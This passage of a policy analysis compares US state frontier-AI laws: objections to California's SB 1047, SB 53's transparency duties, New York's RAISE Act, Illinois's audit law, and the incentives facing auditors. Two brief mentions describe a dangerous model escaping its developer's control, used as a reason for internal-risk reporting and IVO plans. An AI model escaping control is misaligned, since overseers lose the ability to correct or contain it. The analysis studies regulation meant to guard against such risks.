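Open-source advocates also argued that open models are so beneficial that lawmakers should not discourage them at all. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face wrote that open models lower costs for startups and universities and let outside researchers test a model's capabilities and risks. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thought open models could increase competition, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The AI Alliance warned of greater reliance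 on proprietary systems. Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, because computer science students learn by studying open-weight models.

Students and startups that merely used an open model would have had no developer duties under SB 1047. They would have suffered only if the bill had led large developers to release fewer models, so the strength of this objection depends on how many releases the bill would have deterred. In the short run, it probably would have deterred none, and universities could have kept every open model they had. Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations, and Understanding AI noted that the bill wouldn't apply to the Llama models Meta released that month.

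The dispute was about later, more powerful models, for which openness has larger benefits and larger dangers. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, that advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. That advice was based on evidence about the models of that period. Outside testing is an advantage of open models, but a researcher who finds a dangerous ability in published weights cannot remove it from copies that other people hold.

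Critics also feared that the bill would benefit other countries. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Three of the six best open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking method he had helped devise. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, but SB 1047 can't have been the cause because it never took effect.

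After the August amendments, Lofgren and another California congresswoman, Anna Eshoo, added that someone could release a model in another state and Californians could download it (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Wiener's general answer was that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. That would have covered the large American companies but not a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

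### Tests and audits without settled standards

Meta accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner, and said there were no benchmarks for the bill's safety testing. Andreessen Horowitz thought the lack of common measures would make audits hard for both auditors and the businesses they examined. Lofgren claimed the bill required companies to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet published.

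Gandhi replied that the bill did not make NIST guidance mandatory and that NIST had published some in July 2024. The first point is correct, since developers only had to consider such guidance. The second is weaker because the NIST document was a draft, and auditors cannot use advice on managing the risk of misuse to test whether a model is safe enough. Lofgren and Eshoo put the objection better in their later letter, where they called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

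Wiener argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. This is a good answer to objections about testing, because developers can use the best tests available and improve them every year. It is less convincing for audits, because auditors need a standard to measure against.

The August amendments made that problem worse, because the first audits could then have happened before the state issued its rules for auditors. Anthropic thought the rules could lead to well-defined standards, but feared that poor ones would distract auditors from the core safety questions.

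Andreessen Horowitz also worried that competitors could use public-records requests to obtain confidential material from audit reports. The final text let developers redact trade secrets from the versions they published.

### The thresholds and small firms

Wiener repeatedly said that SB 1047 did not cover startups. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several AI startups, including some it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train models. Both overstated their case. The bill would have applied in full to a startup with a large and expensive enough training run, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing for one model.

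Two of Andreessen Horowitz's other arguments misread the text:

- It said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The June text applied the developer duties only to people who trained or fine-tuned a model with enough computing power.
- It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, among them Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, as a sign of how quickly the bill would spread. That threshold was for fine-tuning a covered model. These models had used the computing for their original training, where the threshold was 10^26.

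The firm was right that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning before the August amendments. It also noted that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, so many more models would soon pass a fixed threshold. The $100 million test would have slowed the growth in the number of covered models, because the price of computing falls. thezvi was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027, after which cost would determine which new models the bill covered.

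Before Newsom did, CalChamber complained that the bill ignored cheap but dangerous models, though it did not want more companies regulated. No amendment addressed this objection. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that if the thresholds meant only a few giant firms had to comply, those firms might gain influence over the regulators and use it to protect their position.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

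Fewer opponents discussed the duties of computing cluster operators. Anthropic wanted to remove the customer checks, arguing that they duplicated federal requirements and had little to do with the safety of developers' own work. CalChamber said the checks would invade customers' privacy, force operators to predict what customers intended, and drive business away from American cloud providers.

Legislators kept the customer checks in the final bill, so these objections still applied in full. It is hard to guess a customer's intentions, but few customers rent enough computing power to train a covered model, and those that do are unlikely to be anonymous hobbyists.

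### State or federal action

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill almost entirely on the grounds that Congress should regulate frontier models. It argued that weapons risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread that expertise too thinly. It would have left subjects such as biased hiring and deepfakes to the states. Microsoft was officially neutral, but its lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that it also preferred a national law.

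Wiener complained that OpenAI's letter did not criticize a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly true, although OpenAI did object to the roles of the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models because they were state bodies. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) quotes a letter to Newsom in which two former OpenAI employees said the company claimed to follow most of the bill's "extremely light-touch requirements" voluntarily. OpenAI said the former employees had mischaracterized its position.

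No amendment could have satisfied opponents who wanted Congress to act instead of California. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but did not expect one. Andrews quotes his comparison with data privacy, where Californians would have had no protection if the state had waited for Congress. Anthropic took nearly the same view, and suggested that California could make up for its lack of expertise by drawing on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. Supporters of federal action relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Republicans had promised to repeal. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in late 2026 Congress was still debating frontier AI bills.

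Andreessen Horowitz also argued on constitutional grounds that the bill would burden interstate commerce far more than it benefited California, and that it did not require a developer to have any connection with the state. Wiener maintained that the bill applied to developers doing business in California, but the firm replied that the text contained no such condition. A court would have had to settle this, and Wiener could have avoided the question by writing the condition into the definition of a developer.

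### Regulating models or uses

Many of these complaints reflected a broader objection that the bill regulated AI models when it should have regulated what people do with them. CalChamber called this "regulating the technology itself". Andreessen Horowitz argued that American technology law normally applies once a product reaches consumers, and that companies have prospered because they could research and publish freely before then. Criminal law already prohibits making weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks, so the firm thought legislators should punish people who commit these crimes. Lofgren and Eshoo recommended controlling the physical tools that weapons require.

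The description of the bill was accurate, and no amendment changed that. Whether it was a fault depends on the type of harm. Rules about use work when the user is an employer or a bank that regulators can inspect and fine. They do much less against someone planning mass murder, who already faces the heaviest legal penalties. Controls on laboratory equipment and nuclear material can hinder people who need them, but a cyberattack requires neither. When a model acts with little human oversight, there may be no user whose conduct the law could usefully forbid. In these cases, the developer may be the only party able to prevent the harm.

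California was already considering rules on how AI is used, to address harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, including AB 2930, on impact assessments for automated decisions, and SB 942, on tools for detecting AI-generated content. He explained to Lofgren that Congress often puts related proposals into one package, while California's legislature usually considers them one by one. A legislature could therefore regulate both models and uses. Wiener did not apply this approach to SB 1047, whose audits, whistleblower protections and public computing cluster could also have been separate bills.

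### Which provisions drew the most opposition

The table ranks the provisions by how many of the critics discussed here objected to them. This measure is rough because it counts a coalition of businesses the same as one company. The table leaves out the two general objections about federal action and regulating uses.

| Provision | Critics | Did the objection hold against the final text? |
|---|---|---|
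| Liability, including for fine-tuned versions | Andreessen Horowitz, CalChamber, Lofgren, Meta, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, AI Alliance | Yes for cheap fine-tuned versions; mostly no for the standard of care |
| Tests and audits | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic, Lofgren, Meta, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | Yes for audits, less so for tests |
| Shutdown | Andreessen Horowitz, CalChamber, Li, Lofgren | No for downloaded copies |
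| Thresholds | Andreessen Horowitz, CalChamber, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, NetChoice | Partly |
| State enforcement, including before harm | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic, OpenAI | Partly |
| Customer checks | Anthropic, CalChamber | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Anthropic | Partly |
| Publishing safety protocols | None | No objection to test |

Whistleblower protection met little resistance. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about it, even in lengthy letters. Anthropic accepted the principle but wanted to protect only reports about false statements or breaches of a company's safety protocol. It also wanted to exclude contractors, who might include anyone from data labelers to food vendors. Legislators narrowed the requirements for contractors, but in August Anthropic still thought the protections were too broad and open to abuse. Lofgren and Eshoo,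 who wanted the Assembly to reject the bill, said they would support its whistleblower provisions.

They also called the new duty to report publicly "a positive change". Anthropic had asked for published protocols in July, and in August it called them a major improvement. Most of the other critics wrote before legislators added the duty, so their silence is weak evidence of their views on it. But OpenAI and CalChamber wrote afterwards, when they had good reason to list what they disliked, and neither objected to publication.

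## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: transparency first

In SB 53, his second attempt, Senator Wiener kept the parts of SB 1047 that critics had objected to least: published safety plans, whistleblower protection and the CalCompute computing cluster. He dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the requirement that computing companies check their customers. New York's RAISE Act started much closer to SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace much of its text with California's.

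### The expert working group

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars for advice on what should come next: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. People from both sides of the dispute over the bill reviewed their draft, including Yoshua Bengio and Ion Stoica.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presented the group's conclusions on 17 June without endorsing any particular bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", it favored requiring developers to publish information about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators legal protection, and collecting reports of harmful incidents. It described its principles as a package.

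Newsom had asked for stronger empirical evidence. The group replied that evidence should include simulations, modeling and historical cases as well as harms that have already happened. It pointed to tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and to energy companies, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harm. This partly answers critics who had dismissed the dangers SB 1047 addressed as theoretical, since companies may have evidence of a risk long before the public sees any harm.

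The group did not think transparency was enough. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, quotes its argument that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a new technology. The group added that outside evaluators are more numerous and varied, and that they are independent if they have no contract with the developer. This argument supports independent testing of models better than it supports audits, because a developer normally chooses and pays its own auditor.

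SB 53 left out third-party evaluations, which the group had named as a key instrument for increasing transparency, along with whistleblower protections and public information sharing. The findings in the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, repeat the group's sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations.

The group also advised against generic tests of company size, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and potentially risky model. It thought a computing threshold, if legislators used one at all, might work best as an inexpensive first filter to find developers who deserved closer scrutiny. SB 53 uses both company size and computing thresholds to decide which duties each developer has, with no closer scrutiny afterward.

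### What SB 53 requires

Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, their safeguards, the security of model weights, their use of outside assessors, and the risks of using their own models internally. They must review the framework every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

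Unlike SB 1047, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a modest one is lawful if the company follows it. A company could probably even state that it does not use outside assessors.

Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. They may include it in a system card, a technical document that many companies already publish with their models. They can redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not let the Attorney General demand the unredacted version.

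A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report on it. But a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This matters because a dangerous model could escape its developer's control, or help with AI research, before the public knows it exists.

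All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too. The Office may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least as strict.

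SB 53 keeps CalCompute as a plan that depends on later funding, as in SB 1047. Its whistleblower chapter protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors.

### How the bill shrank between July and September

The Senate first passed SB 53 37–0, when it was mainly a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener added the transparency duties on 8 July, three weeks after the working group published its report. At the committee hearing on 16 July, he accepted further amendments, most of which made the bill stricter.

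The most important one required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The developer would keep the full report, and the auditor would send the Attorney General a short summary.

This was a compliance audit, so auditors would not have had to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", which SB 1047 would have required of them. The committee acknowledged that few qualified auditors existed but argued that a known start date would give the market time to grow.

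Legislators had removed the audit requirement by September. The second Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

| Subject | July draft, with committee amendments | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue test | More than $100 million for any duty | More than $500 million for the heavier duties |
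| Shutting a model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No specific disclosure |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if death or injury results |
| Model first reaches the developer's own danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable on that ground alone |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published, with redactions | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, by seriousness | $1 million |
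| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The shutdown duty disappeared in two steps. The July draft of SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and it exempted models outside their control, which ended the earlier dispute over downloaded copies. The enacted law requires a general description of how the developer responds to incidents, which need not mention shutdown.

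The enacted law has a higher revenue threshold than the July draft, but it also covers some developers that the draft would have exempted. The draft would have placed no transparency duties on a developer with less than $100 million in revenue, however powerful its model, while the enacted law gives such a developer the basic duties to publish and to report incidents.

The penalty change also helped companies less than it appears to, because it raised the maximum fine for minor violations. Under the July draft, a developer that unknowingly published a document late and endangered nobody faced a fine of at most $10,000, and could avoid a first fine by fixing the mistake within 30 days. The final law removed this option and replaced the tiers with a single maximum of $1 million. A court must still consider how severe the violation is, so it would probably impose far less than the maximum for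 a late document. For a knowing, dangerous and repeated violation, the maximum fell by 90%.

Removing so many duties seems to have changed few votes. The Senate approved the final bill by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, compared with 29 to 9 for SB 1047. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 on 29 September and presented it as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports.

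### Support and opposition in California

Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis. The company said it already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. It argued that without a law, competition could give companies a growing incentive to cut back on safety and disclosure. This is a good argument for making voluntary practices compulsory, but because those practices already existed, the bill required little new from the leading companies.

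Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, but none appears on the committee's list of supporters or opponents of SB 53. Trade associations led the opposition instead. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the paperwork impractical. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

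CalChamber and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, took a more moderate position. They opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, but welcomed the changes already made. Their objections in September were mostly about details:

- **Company size.** They cited the working group's warning about small developers and argued that the law should depend on a model's risk. They were right that revenue is a poor measure of danger. But removing the revenue test alone would probably not have covered DeepSeek, their own example, because its models used far less computing power than the threshold.
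- **Modified models.** They wanted the bill to say that a developer has no duties for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially changed. The text remains unclear on this, but less depends on it than under SB 1047, because SB 53 does not make developers liable for the harm itself.
- **Security.** They feared that hackers or foreign governments would steal the confidential risk summaries from the state. In July, CalChamber's coalition had also compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting the locations of its cameras online. Legislators met that complaint by removing the requirement to describe practices "in specific detail".
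- **Penalties.** They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, and more flexibility when a company could not finish investigating an incident within 15 days. The law lets developers amend a report later, which answers most of the second point.

As in 2024, none of these objections challenged the basic idea that developers should publish a safety framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators also began with a broad bill, but they removed different parts of it. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The March 2025 draft, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), closely resembled SB 1047. It required a published safety protocol, appropriate safeguards and a yearly outside audit of compliance, and it protected employees, contractors and corporate officers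 who reported serious risks. It also barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Legislators passed a shorter version on 12 June, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It did not require audits or protect employees, but it kept the duty to have safeguards and the ban on risky releases, which Wiener had left out of SB 53.

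| Subject | Draft of March 2025 | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| AI-specific whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and officers | None | None |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Barred | Barred | No bar |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent |
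| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 5% of the cost of computing for the developer's frontier models | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for later violations | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |

The switch to fixed penalties in June favored the biggest companies. A developer that had spent $2 billion on computing would have faced a maximum penalty of $100 million for a first violation under the March draft, but only $10 million under the June bill. For a developer that had spent $200 million, the maximum was the same under both versions.

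Accounts of the act often misdate these changes. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the 2026 amendments removed the audits and employee protection, but legislators had removed both before they passed the bill. California's committee made a similar mistake in July 2025. Relying on an earlier version of the New York bill, it cited the RAISE Act's passage as a sign of how important audits were to support adding them to SB 53.

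Hochul received the bill in December. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and that legislators then won some changes. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the weakening of the bill to pressure from the technology industry.

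A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill amending it, which makes it easier to remove parts of a comprehensive bill. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. Putting the bar on risky releases in the same bill as the other duties did not protect it, because Hochul could insist on removing it and still keep the rest.

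The amended RAISE Act takes its framework, transparency report and most of its definitions from SB 53. It omits the whistleblower protections for employees that California kept and the audits in New York's own first draft.

The New York law is stricter in other respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They must also describe their safety plans in detail, according to the Senate sponsor's statement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers, will enforce the law and publish a yearly report on AI safety.

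Large developers must file a statement identifying certain owners and points of contact before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This is closer to registration than licensing, because developers have to file and pay but do not have to prove that their models are safe.

The new office can also write rules, and Cooley notes that it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. New York could therefore require more disclosure without passing another bill. California would usually need new legislation, because its Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

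### Compliance since January 2026

Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish frameworks that address the ten subjects. Anyone can check whether a framework covers them, but it is much harder to find out whether a company follows its framework.

Incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public-records law. The state's anonymized yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, may show how many incidents developers reported, but not which developer had the most. Because SB 53 doesn't require audits, the Attorney General will probably learn of violations from employees, visible accidents and inconsistencies between a company's published documents.

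SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it penalizes large developers that break their own promises. Suppose a company, Cedar, promises not to release any model that a named test shows can help beginners make a known pathogen. A competitor, Dogwood, promises only to consider appropriate safeguards. If both release models that the test shows can do this, Cedar has violated SB 53 and faces a fine of up to $1 million, while Dogwood has probably complied. The July draft would have reduced this problem by requiring auditors to identify promises too unclear to check.

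Cedar cannot easily switch to Dogwood's weaker wording, though. It would have to publish the new framework and justify the change within 30 days, which would give journalists, researchers and customers something specific to criticize. The law therefore does more to stop companies from quietly dropping good commitments than to make them adopt good ones. Illinois has since added audits to its own law, while California still relies on the Attorney General and public pressure.

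New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no compliance record yet. Its requirement for detailed plans may make a framework like Dogwood's harder to defend, especially if the new office writes rules about how much detail is enough.

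## Audit laws and audit-only bills: Illinois, California and Virginia

In 2026, three states passed laws about AI audits. Illinois required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the duties created by the same act. California created a way to recognize qualified auditors but did not require anyone to hire them, and Virginia only ordered a study.

### Illinois adds audits to California's model

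Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes its definitions and the ten subjects of its safety framework from SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audits among the act's main additions, along with stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI regulation.

The bill passed quickly. Legislators announced it on 13 May 2026 in a package of eight, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. They kept the audits, transparency duties, incident reports and whistleblower protection in a single bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate on 21 May and 110 to 0 in the House on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

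The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing ownership statements and paying fees. The duty to publish a safety framework starts a year later, along with the audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these rules for them:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later |
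| Competence | The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards |
| Independence | Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other |
| Payment | The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results |
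| Access | The auditor sees all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents; the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises |
| Contents of the report | Whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest |
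| Publication | Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a developer's first failure to have an audit and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General may sue. The act has no penalty for a careless auditor.

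These compliance audits cover the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. Auditors do not have to check whether a developer reported incidents on time or followed the whistleblower rules, because those requirements are in other sections of the act.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, pointed out the main limit of this approach, which is that a developer could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The audits may not even discourage vague promises like those of the fictional company Dogwood, because SB 315, unlike the July 2025 draft of SB 53, does not require auditors to identify promises too unclear to check.

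The state will also see less than the auditor does, because the developer may redact trade secrets and security details when the Attorney General asks for the report. Legislators exempted any unredacted reports the state holds from the public-records law, so they apparently expected it to obtain some, perhaps through lawsuits.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. In April 2026, OpenAI's representative told Illinois senators that the company still thought the federal government was best placed to lead, but that California, New York and Illinois could together set a national direction. A third state with nearly the same rules as the first two adds little to what these companies must do, and makes different rules elsewhere less likely.

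The trade association TechNet objected specifically to the audits, telling a Senate committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The claim about subjectivity is overstated for a compliance audit, but TechNet was right about the standards. The act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants developed mainly for financial accounts. Those standards don't cover how to test a claim about safeguards against biological weapons.

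Illinois would let developers follow an equivalent federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law requires both independent audits and incident reporting. California's SB 53 lets developers substitute a federal incident-reporting rule even if federal law doesn't require audits.

The Illinois audit rule is a single subsection, and California could pass a similar rule as a separate bill because SB 53 already requires a framework. A state with no framework law would have to pass one before the audit rule or at the same time.

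### California's SB 813: auditors that nobody has to hire

California legislators have repeatedly tried to require AI audits, but they removed the requirements from SB 53, from a law on companion chatbots and from a bill on bias in health care, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In July 2026 the committee found that California had not enacted an audit requirement for AI systems. It quoted CalChamber and three other industry groups, who called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards.

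The shortage of AI auditors is partly circular, because few firms will train auditors while no law requires audits, and legislators hesitate to require audits while there are few auditors. Illinois addressed demand first, giving the market eighteen months' notice of its audit requirement. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, addressed the supply of auditors first and offered developers a reward for using them.

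The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organization that hoped to become one of the certifying bodies itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes how the first version would have worked:

1. A private body applied to the Attorney General to become a "multistakeholder regulatory organization", which later versions called an independent verification organization (IVO). It submitted a plan for auditing developers and for dealing with dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping control.
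2. The Attorney General considered the quality of the plan, the body's staff and its independence from the AI industry. The Attorney General could not change the plan, and had to designate at least one body. Each designation lasted three years.
3. A developer could ask a designated body to certify that it had taken "heightened care" and followed best practices.
4. If a certified model or application injured someone or damaged property, the certificate was a complete defense to a lawsuit, except for intentional misconduct.
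5. The body had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements. The Attorney General could revoke the body's designation if, for example, it systematically ignored its own plan or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

The fourth step drew the most criticism. The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make a later injury look intentional.

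Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, objected to the legal shield more generally. It argued that a court can already treat compliance with a good safety standard as evidence that a company took care. The shield would therefore matter most when the certifying body's standards were poor, which is when victims most need to be able to sue.

The shield did not win the industry's support either, though it would have protected technology companies. CalChamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, that the Attorney General lacked technical expertise, and that the certifying bodies excluded industry. TechNet preferred established standards organizations such as the ISO. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warned in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* against deciding too early who certifies companies.

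A group of academics and other experts supported the bill on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate. That supports letting experts update the standards, but it doesn't justify shielding certified companies from liability. The best argument for the shield is that companies need some reward for joining a voluntary scheme. The committee thought a certificate might be worth having even without the shield, because customers and government buyers would trust it.

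Legislators weakened the reward and changed the overseer several times:

| Version | Who oversees the auditors | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General, who must also write conflict-of-interest rules | Court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, but contrary evidence can overturn this |
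| June 2026 | A new seven-member state commission | None specified |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 after McNerney agreed to replace the complete defense with a presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The commission was removed from the bill after CalChamber argued that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The Assembly passed the final version 67–6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

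Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. It also states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. California will therefore designate auditors, but its frontier AI law does not require developers to use them.

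They may find some in Illinois, where the first mandatory audits begin on the same date. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence but has no list of auditors who qualify, and a California designation would be an obvious way to show competence.

### Virginia's SB 384: from licenses to a study

Virginia legislators considered a similar scheme in SB 384, which Senator Angelia Williams Graves introduced in January 2026. The introduced version would have let private bodies apply to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency for an IVO license, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026). License holders would have assessed whether AI models and applications followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage.

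On 4 February, the Senate's finance committee proposed replacing the bill's whole text with a study by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative body (Virginia General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 384*, 2026). A committee budget amendment set aside $25,000 for the study, presumably far less than a licensing office would cost.

The Virginia General Assembly approved the study by votes of 40 to 0 and 84 to 14. Fathom (2026) celebrated Virginia as the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation, although the law created no IVOs. But the study does cover useful questions. The commission must examine how other states assess AI models and what a system of IVOs would cost. If it recommends one, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and whether any state agency could run it.

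The idea has spread beyond these two states. TechNet pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and complained that developers could face several conflicting definitions of best practice. Members of Congress also included licensed IVOs in their federal drafts.

### Why auditors might compete to be lenient

All these schemes let the developer choose and pay its auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared this would create a "race to the bottom", in which certifying bodies lower their standards to attract clients.

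The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. Suppose an audit firm has four clients that each pay it $5 million a year. If it gives one a bad report and that client leaves, the firm loses a quarter of its income, and the other three may worry that they will get bad reports too. A firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one. Catastrophes are also rare, so a lenient auditor could work for years before anyone discovered its mistakes.

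Concern for reputation can counteract a race to the bottom among auditors. A developer that wants customers to trust it has a reason to choose a strict auditor, because a report from one known to approve everyone carries little weight. This incentive is strongest when the developer wants the audit mainly to earn trust. Under the first version of SB 813, a certificate protected the developer in court regardless of how well respected its issuer was, so a strict auditor had nothing extra to offer. Removing this liability shield therefore also reduced the pressure on auditors to lower their standards.

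Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. One scandal is not enough to tell how often auditors favor the clients who pay them, but Congress was concerned enough to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from executives to independent directors, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

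### Licensing, conflict rules and other remedies

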